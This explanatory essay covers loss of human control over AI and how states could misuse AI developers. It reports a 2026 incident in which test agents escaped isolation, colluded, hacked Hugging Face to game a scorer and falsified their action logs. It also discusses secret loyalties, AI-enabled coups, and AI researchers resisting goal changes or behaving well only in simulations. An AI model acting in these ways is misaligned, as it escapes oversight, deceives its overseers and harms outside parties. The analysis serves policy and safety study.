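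3. **AI takes over much of the security forces.** Fewer soldiers and police officers are left who could refuse an order or side with a protest. Better surveillance also lets the state stop unrest before it grows.
4. **The law becomes harder to understand.** AI systems help to write laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases, and the results may be too complex for people to follow.
5. **People lose influence while life may seem to improve.** Crime might fall and public services might get better. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards need more AI to check the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.
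6. **The state stops serving people at all.** In this extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, even basic freedoms are at risk.

Kulveit and colleagues count this as a loss of human control because people end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People can lose control without anyone seizing it. Each AI system could do what its immediate user wants while the government as a whole drifts away from what voters, and even politicians, would choose. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. They also think the loss could become effectively irreversible, since a state that doesn't need its people has little to fear from strikes or protests.

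The third step would also help the head of government stay in office. But the head of government chooses the policy, while in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the politicians gradually lose influence along with everyone else.

The process closely resembles erosion of control. It also fits what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* describes as passive loss of control, a term from the International AI Safety Report for people delegating important decisions to AI because of competition or trust. The 2026 definition fits less well, because someone could still be in charge of each system even though nobody controlled the result.

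One key disagreement is whether voters would stop the process while they still could. Discussing extreme inequality, Barak argues that a democratic government would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that companies profiting from replacing people would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Voters might also see little reason to object during the fifth step, when services are good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted as people lose power. If the disruption along the way slowed AI development, the later steps might never happen.

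### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran AI agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

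OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

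Many of the agents had impossible exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises, but believed an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. The scorer never checked their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

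Some agents recognised that the attack was probably outside their task. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of how OpenAI regained control comes from the company.

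OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to act earlier. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents later overloaded the service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after a new alert and contact with Hugging Face. By then the attack had wound down, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the work involving that family of models by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

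OpenAI therefore lost control of its agents under any definition centred on the developer. The incident also meets the literal wording of the EU code, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, even though it could shut them down once it understood what was happening. It does not meet the 2026 international definition, because regaining control took days and was not extremely costly. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

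Stix and colleagues' scale is harder to apply. The agents took limited private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers or products, so the harm was probably well below $1.4 billion. That suggests the incident was a deviation, but deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and halt work on a family of models. Governments and humanity at large never lost control.

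### Was the misalignment "bounded"?

Barak published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on 13 July, the last day of the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. In it, he proposed that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or break obvious rules to complete it, but don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. Barak uses "bounded" to describe the model's aims, while Stix and colleagues use it to describe the damage.

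Barak concluded from this that if one model does a job and another monitors it, they should not conspire, because neither has a secret agenda to share. Developers can then use AI to supervise AI. He added that he had not defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it was the main kind of misalignment in current models. He also warned that it could still do extreme harm in high-stakes uses.

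Everything the agents did came from trying to pass a test, which supports his view. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's commercial products use this system, but the tests didn't.

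The agents' cooperation is harder to reconcile with Barak's claim. Agents with different exercises worked together, and some risked their own exercise to gather information for the others. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own task and pursued access and credentials that might help the group. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. None of the agents was a monitor, so this did not directly test whether a monitor would conspire. It does show that models with different instructions can work together against the people testing them if they have a common reason to, such as fooling the same scorer. A monitor might have such a reason if its own success depended on the work it was checking.

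OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focused on the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These accounts are compatible, because a rare combination of causes can still reveal weaknesses that matter elsewhere, including a slow response to early warnings.

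An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, plays down the incident further. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. This largely matches OpenAI's explanation. But people can lose control of a system that has no will of its own, and none of the definitions above requires one.

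The essay also calls misalignment an "incoherent" concept, because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website without being told to. Classifying the bioweapon case as misuse answers much of this objection. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the concept assumes a single human will for AI to follow, when people disagree about what AI should do. For example, a model that obeyed the head of government would be aligned with its user but opposed to the wishes of most voters.

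They also claim that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. That describes the ExploitGym tests, but the behaviour began earlier, in ordinary training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't reach without internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get online.

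## How could a state misuse an AI developer?

A government can take control from an AI developer even if the developer's models follow every instruction. By contrast, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 because they did things nobody had asked them to do. A government can buy access to the models, compel the company by law, become its owner, steal the model weights, or make an informal agreement with the people who run it. These routes differ in what they require of the government and in who could stop it, but their appeal is similar, since AI can do work that officials and soldiers might refuse to do.

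### Why rulers have needed willing people

Kulveit and colleagues note that even a dictatorship needs people to run its police. Barak (2026), in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, points out that East Germany used one percent of its population as informants, in addition to its secret police's full-time staff. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, writes that a company, government or army fails today if its people walk out, but an automated one could carry on with only its leaders.

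The AI tax officials Barak describes would not leak a plan to pursue the government's opponents, and they might not recognise one. A human auditor who reads the news may work out why certain people are being audited. An AI agent starts fresh with each task and may be unable to tell that somebody chose the taxpayer for political reasons. Even if every agent were well aligned and audited each person honestly, the persecution would still go ahead.

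Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes three mechanisms.

One is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly obey a particular leader. Forethought imagines a country that buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

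A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden allegiance. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build a next generation of systems that appear to serve customers but secretly serve him. Each generation would pass this allegiance to the next, until the armed forces were using some of the systems. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier once AI does the research, because fewer people would be watching.

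With *exclusive access*, a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else and use it for hacking, propaganda, political strategy or weapons design. Officials could gain this access by restricting the best models on security grounds and exempting themselves. Exclusive access also helps with the other two mechanisms. A head of state could ask a private AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army, and then whether those systems are loyal enough to support a coup.

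Forethought and Barak disagree about how capable the AI must be. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, which is far beyond what AI could do when it wrote. Barak thinks current models are already at or near the level needed to automate much of a tax agency's work, and that a government doesn't need robots because it already has a monopoly on force. Much of the difference comes from who is trying to take power. Someone outside government has to overcome an army, while a head of government who already commands the police mainly needs administrative work done and enough officers willing to act on it.

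### The state as customer

To become a customer, a government needs money and a use that the company will accept. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four US AI companies signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. National security agencies have reportedly used one of these companies' models, Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems.

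The government gets current models, and the company's engineers often help run them. On classified networks, the government also uses the models in secret, which makes abuse harder to detect. Barak notes that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files.

The obstacles to such misuse are the contract and the company's technical safeguards. Barak, whose employer OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, trusts the safeguards more, which include monitoring and company engineers on site. He argues that the scale of mass surveillance makes it easier to catch than some other kinds of misuse. A terrorist might need to get past a model's safeguards only once, while a surveillance agency would have to do it repeatedly without anyone noticing.

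Readers of Barak's essay objected that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, so a monitor that sees one request at a time might miss it. The overall pattern could reveal it, but only if the company keeps records of what its customer does. A contract may not help much either. One reader quoted Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, who says a contractor usually can't end a government contract even if the government breaks it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, expects usage policies to fail against governments and wants laws instead.

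Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single compromised system controls the armed forces. But competition between suppliers also makes it harder for developers to prevent misuse, because if one refuses to help with surveillance, the government can turn to another.

### Legal compulsion

If the company refuses, the government needs a law that lets it give orders and courts that will uphold them. In the United States the most likely law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the Act's powers.

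The best-established power under the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's, so the government gets the same AI model as other customers, only sooner. A broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Presidents used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but courts have hardly tested it. The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this provision in an order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

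The main dispute is whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, notes that some agencies believe it can, but he thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. A regulation under the Act lets companies reject orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, as when it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

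So a lot depends on what counts as a new product. In the first of two demands that Rozenshtein compares, the government wants a model without the contract terms that forbid surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials would say that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale have changed. The company would say that its limits are part of the product and that it offers no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation gives the government the stronger argument, though not a decisive one.

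The government could also order the company to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a New York magistrate judge rejected in one case. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the comparison only partly helps developers. They could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making them express values they reject, but the law here is unsettled.

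The head of government in the running example ordered a developer to drop the contract terms and remove the trained-in refusals. Under US law, the first order would have a stronger legal basis than the second, though no court has ruled on either. Lawfare reported that the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but apparently dropped the threat.

A threat to use the Defense Production Act can make a company comply before a court rules on whether the order is lawful. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest while it asks a court to step in, which can take days. Officials may also use the Act as leverage over decisions it doesn't cover. In November 2026, Pentagon leaders discussed using it to press the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Washington Post report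 relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's managers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, but one official said the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board hadn't felt threatened.

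Congress can change or end these powers. Phillips (2026) reported in September 2026, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that the Act was due to expire in December. According to *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), Congress has extended it many times, and presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries by defining national defence more and more broadly.

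Governments can also withhold permissions that developers need. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days (Harris and Cho). By October the Trump administration had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. A government can't use these powers to order a developer to build a surveillance tool, but it can punish one that refuses by withholding approval for its next release.

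### Public ownership

A state that owned an AI developer outright could give it instructions directly, rather than making demands of an outside company. It would also get the model weights, the computing power and the authority to hire and fire staff. To take ownership, the US government would need a willing seller or a law, and the Constitution requires it to pay fairly for property it takes.

Most proposals in 2026 were far more limited than that. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public fund to hold half the stock of the largest AI companies. President Trump talked about government stakes, and OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

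Supporters of public ownership argue mainly about who should benefit from AI and whom the public can trust with it. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if technology executives are right that AI will destroy vast numbers of livelihoods, they can hardly complain about partial nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs should not control it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the state to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They point to the US government's record in space and telecommunications,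 and argue that a public owner could align models to democratic values instead of profit.

Government ownership of AI companies has opponents on both the right and the left. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to both outright ownership and smaller stakes because officials would choose which companies and technologies succeed. He also sees a danger to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Mike Masnick of Techdirt sees Trump's talk of stakes as a demand for a cut in return for leaving companies alone.

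Some critics suspect that AI companies have their own reasons to welcome the state. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, accused AI companies of turning to government to escape lawsuits. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) warned that companies would give the government stock because they expected it to protect them once it had money at stake. Schneier and Sanders preferred an energy tax and AI models that public institutions build and run.

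The danger of misuse depends on who gives a developer its orders, though most of this debate is about money. *Soft Nationalization*, in a reply to a reader, distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. A fund with no votes could hold half of a developer's stock without giving the head of government access to its models. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a similar arrangement, in which a separate fund has limited voting rights and firewalls against political control. He worries most about a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once. Such a government could offer a contract, delay a licence and vote at the shareholders' meeting to get the same surveillance tool.

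Firewalls depend on people who can enforce them against the government. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) similarly argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned company. Enforcement is harder in China, which Kalash counts among the countries trying to reduce their dependence on private or foreign AI infrastructure. Courts there answer to the ruling party, so a developer could not expect a judge to block an order from the party's leaders. Forethought says its account of AI-enabled coups applies to autocracies too, but it designed its remedies for democracies.

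Forethought is most worried about a government merging AI development into a single project. Rival developers would no longer have comparable models to check it with, and a few officials could control access to the only advanced AI. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

### Theft of model weights

To steal a model, a government needs a way into the developer's systems or an accomplice on the developer's staff, as well as enough computing power to run the model. It could then use its copy without a contract or monitoring by the developer. It could retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, or avoid the need for retraining by stealing one of the "helpful-only" models with few safeguards that developers keep for internal use. Forethought recommends security strong enough to keep even a company's senior executives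 from getting unauthorised access to such models.

A state that steals a model's weights is still limited by its computing power. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030. A government with stolen weights but few chips could run only a fraction of that number. The stolen model would also become outdated as the developer improved its own version. If AI speeds up research, a delay of a few months could leave the state far behind.

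For this reason, a foreign government might prefer to tamper with the developer's models instead of copying them. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who could insert secret loyalties. Tampering requires deeper access than theft and must go undetected for much longer.

The shortage of chips and the model's age would do little to protect a country's citizens from their own rulers. A year-old model can sort private messages about as well as it did when it was new. A state could also steal from a developer within its own borders, where its police and intelligence agencies can search offices and pressure staff. The developer would have to protect its weights from the authorities to whom it would normally report a break-in.

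### Alliance with a company's leaders

Misuse requires the fewest people to agree when a head of government and a developer's chief executive work together. The government brings contracts, legal cover and the armed forces, and the executive brings the models and the authority to change them. Together they could use any of the three mechanisms. Executives can ask for unrestricted, unmonitored access to the best models by saying it makes them more productive, and officials can cite national security. Forethought thinks employees would find it hard to stop either request.

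Some of the conditions for misuse can arise without anyone planning it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials who limit the best models to trusted partners and shift AI policy towards intelligence agencies. He attributes this to hurried decisions, not malice, but it leaves fewer people outside government who know what the models can do.

The same is true of personal ties. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. Trump had told reporters, "We have to protect our brilliant people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The episode shows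 that a president can help decide who runs a company the whole AI industry depends on. It isn't a case of state misuse, because Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and there is no sign that anyone asked for anything improper in return.

An alliance has to get past engineers who might notice what they are building, auditors who look for hidden loyalties, and legislators. Lau and colleagues note that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

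The allies also have good reason to distrust each other. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce can do without his closest supporters, including the executive who supplied it. The executive can also betray the ruler. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, the US government puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of its only advanced AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems and instructs those systems to make every new model secretly loyal to him. The military deploys the models, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

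### Could a government trust a developer it had seized?

Compulsion and ownership seem to give a government everything it needs. That may not be true once AI does most of a developer's research.

Suppose a developer distrusts the government and expects officials to try to impose new goals on its models one day. It has a motive to prepare, for example by giving the AI systems that do its research values that they will defend and pass on to the models they build. Officials then order these systems to build a model that puts the head of government first, and the systems report that they have done so. To verify this, the officials have to look for sabotage and hidden loyalties in the work of systems that are faster than they are and understand the research better.

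Even developers find this hard. OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until a week after the break-in ended. A government would probably have fewer qualified people, and some of the best might refuse to help. The AI researchers might also resist even if the developer hadn't prepared them to, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from replacing that goal.

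This argument applies only after AI has taken over most of the research, so a government that moved early would avoid the problem. It also assumes that the AI systems doing the research would notice and care if someone changed their direction, but a system could be excellent at research and still pursue whatever goal it was given.

There are several replies even if those conditions hold:

- Officials could threaten the staff instead of trying to outwit the AI, and most employees would have little to gain from fighting their own government. This works less well if the staff no longer understand the research.
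- The government could run the new model through hundreds of thousands of simulated military missions. But a model that recognises a simulation could behave well until its deployment.
- Officials could use a rival developer's AI to check the work, provided that the rival isn't too far behind and that its AI is trustworthy.
- If the models would not obey, the government could shut down the data centres. It would lose much of the research, but a more compliant developer might then take the lead.
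- An AI system with aims of its own might welcome the change, because serving a government could bring it more influence than serving a company. The seizure would then seem to succeed, and the officials could lose control later.

None of these gives the government certainty, but it might not need certainty. An official who believes that a rival country is about to win a war may accept a good chance that the model is loyal. The protection also depends on the route:

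| Route | What the government needs from the AI | Protection from the difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Existing models for government work | Little; officials can check samples of the results |
| Legal compulsion | An existing model without its limits, or a retrained one | Little if only the contract changes; more if AI does the retraining |
| Public ownership | Control over future models | Considerable, if AI does the research |
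| Theft | A working copy | Little, unless the thief wants AI to develop it further |
| Alliance | Help from systems that the company's leaders control | Depends on whether the leaders can check their own systems, and whether the government trusts them |

The difficulty of checking is therefore most useful against a government that wants to control future AI development, and does little to stop a head of government who wants to use a finished model to read messages and direct police.

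More AI expertise in government would also change the balance of power between the state and developers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI body, as part of a plan to help the state understand automated AI research. Officials with that knowledge could catch a developer that hid a dangerous result, but they could also check more easily whether a developer the state had seized was following their orders.

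### When the company is stronger than the state

A developer whose models no government can redirect would hold a great deal of power that nobody else can check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that such a developer could come to threaten the state.

She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already use it to find and fix weaknesses that other AI systems could exploit, and armies may come to depend on it too. The leading developers are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, that gap could become an enormous difference in capability. The government would then have to rely on the leading developer's AI for protection against that same AI.

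The company could build AI systems that are loyal to its chief executive and sell them to the government. Cotra compares this to a government staffed by foreign double agents. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both outcomes depend on AI progress accelerating rapidly, because slower progress gives rivals time to catch up and the state time to respond.

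Keeping several companies at the same level would help, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would check that companies do both.

A reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling model releases and the goals that developers train into their models. Cotra's remedies would have mixed effects against that danger. A rule that opened the best models to every buyer would help journalists, courts and opposition parties keep up with the government, but it conflicts with the restrictions on access that Leicht describes. A law-abiding model should refuse to help a head of government who stays in office after losing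 an election, but it could do so only if it knew the result. Barak's example of the tax auditors shows how easily an official could leave the result out of the instructions.

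## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In February 2026 the US government banned its agencies from using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The dispute shows that a government may be willing to punish a developer for keeping limits on its models and has powerful ways to do so. It is not evidence that officials planned to misuse the models, and no catastrophe followed.

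Anthropic's lawsuit put emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides on the public record. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

### The contract and its two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed a two-year contract with the company in July 2025.

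The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human involved.

Only the contract enforced these limits. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring software couldn't block anything. Anthropic relied on the department to follow the contract and might never have learned of a breach.

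In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

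Amodei explained the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine them into a profile of anyone. Much of this may be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it, and Anthropic wanted a binding limit of its own.

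Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI made too many mistakes to run them. He also doubted that they could match the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

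Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His answer on surveillance doesn't address Amodei's example, which concerned data the government can buy legally. But the court's account of the facts describes no plan for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials could have rejected the limits just because they thought a supplier shouldn't set them. Parnell's denial wouldn't bind his successors, whereas a contract term would at least give Anthropic something to enforce.

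### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He would also cut it off from the rest of the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

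Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He said the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company. He also called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since a military that depends on a product has good reason to worry that the supplier might withhold it. But this worry doesn't explain a ban that also covered agencies with no military role.

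President Trump announced that ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate during that time. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do this.

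OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and noted that even OpenAI had called the announcement of the deal confusing. Anthropic had hardly any technical oversight of Claude Gov, so the technical safeguards that Barak prefers to contract terms would have been little help to it, and it had more reason to insist on the contract.

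On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation and called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The formal letter of designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The pressure quickly affected Anthropic's business. Several agencies cut off Claude before the formal designation, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

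Yet Anthropic kept its limits, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That doesn't show that the company could have withstood the full ban, because a court suspended most of the ban after a month. A smaller developer, or one that relied more on government contracts, might have given in. The government had shown it could make refusal expensive, but it hadn't got the unrestricted use of Claude it wanted.

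### What each side feared

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He supported this with three episodes:

- In a meeting on 4 December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
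- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to a software supplier.
- Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

The Pentagon's best argument applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Commanders need to know beforehand that a system will work, because people could die if it refuses a lawful order or if officers have to wait for the company's permission. Voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over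 lawful uses, because this leaves the military uncertain whether the system will be available.

The evidence for sabotage was much weaker. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach, alter or switch off a model once the department had it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government did not contest this in court, but argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. This is the danger of secret loyalties that Forethought describes, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

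Anthropic's best argument was that allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the government to judge its own conduct, often in secret and under laws that predate AI surveillance. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation and did not want a role in operational decisions. It asked for only two limits, which the department would know about before signing. Amodei also accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

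This argument has weaknesses too. Anthropic had no direct way of knowing whether officials obeyed the limits, so enforcing them would probably have required a leak or a whistleblower. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the company would have had a say in individual operations after all whenever the military wanted an exception.

Anthropic feared that a state would misuse a developer's models, while the Pentagon feared a developer that the state couldn't control, a milder version of the one in Cotra's scenario. Both fears could be justified, and reducing one threat can increase the other. A contract limit gives citizens some protection from officials, but it also gives an unelected company influence over the armed forces.

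Both sides cited the unreliability of AI models, though neither argued that Claude might seize power. Amodei gave it as a reason not to let Claude choose targets, while Michael warned that models could "drift" or contain hidden biases and argued against depending on Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

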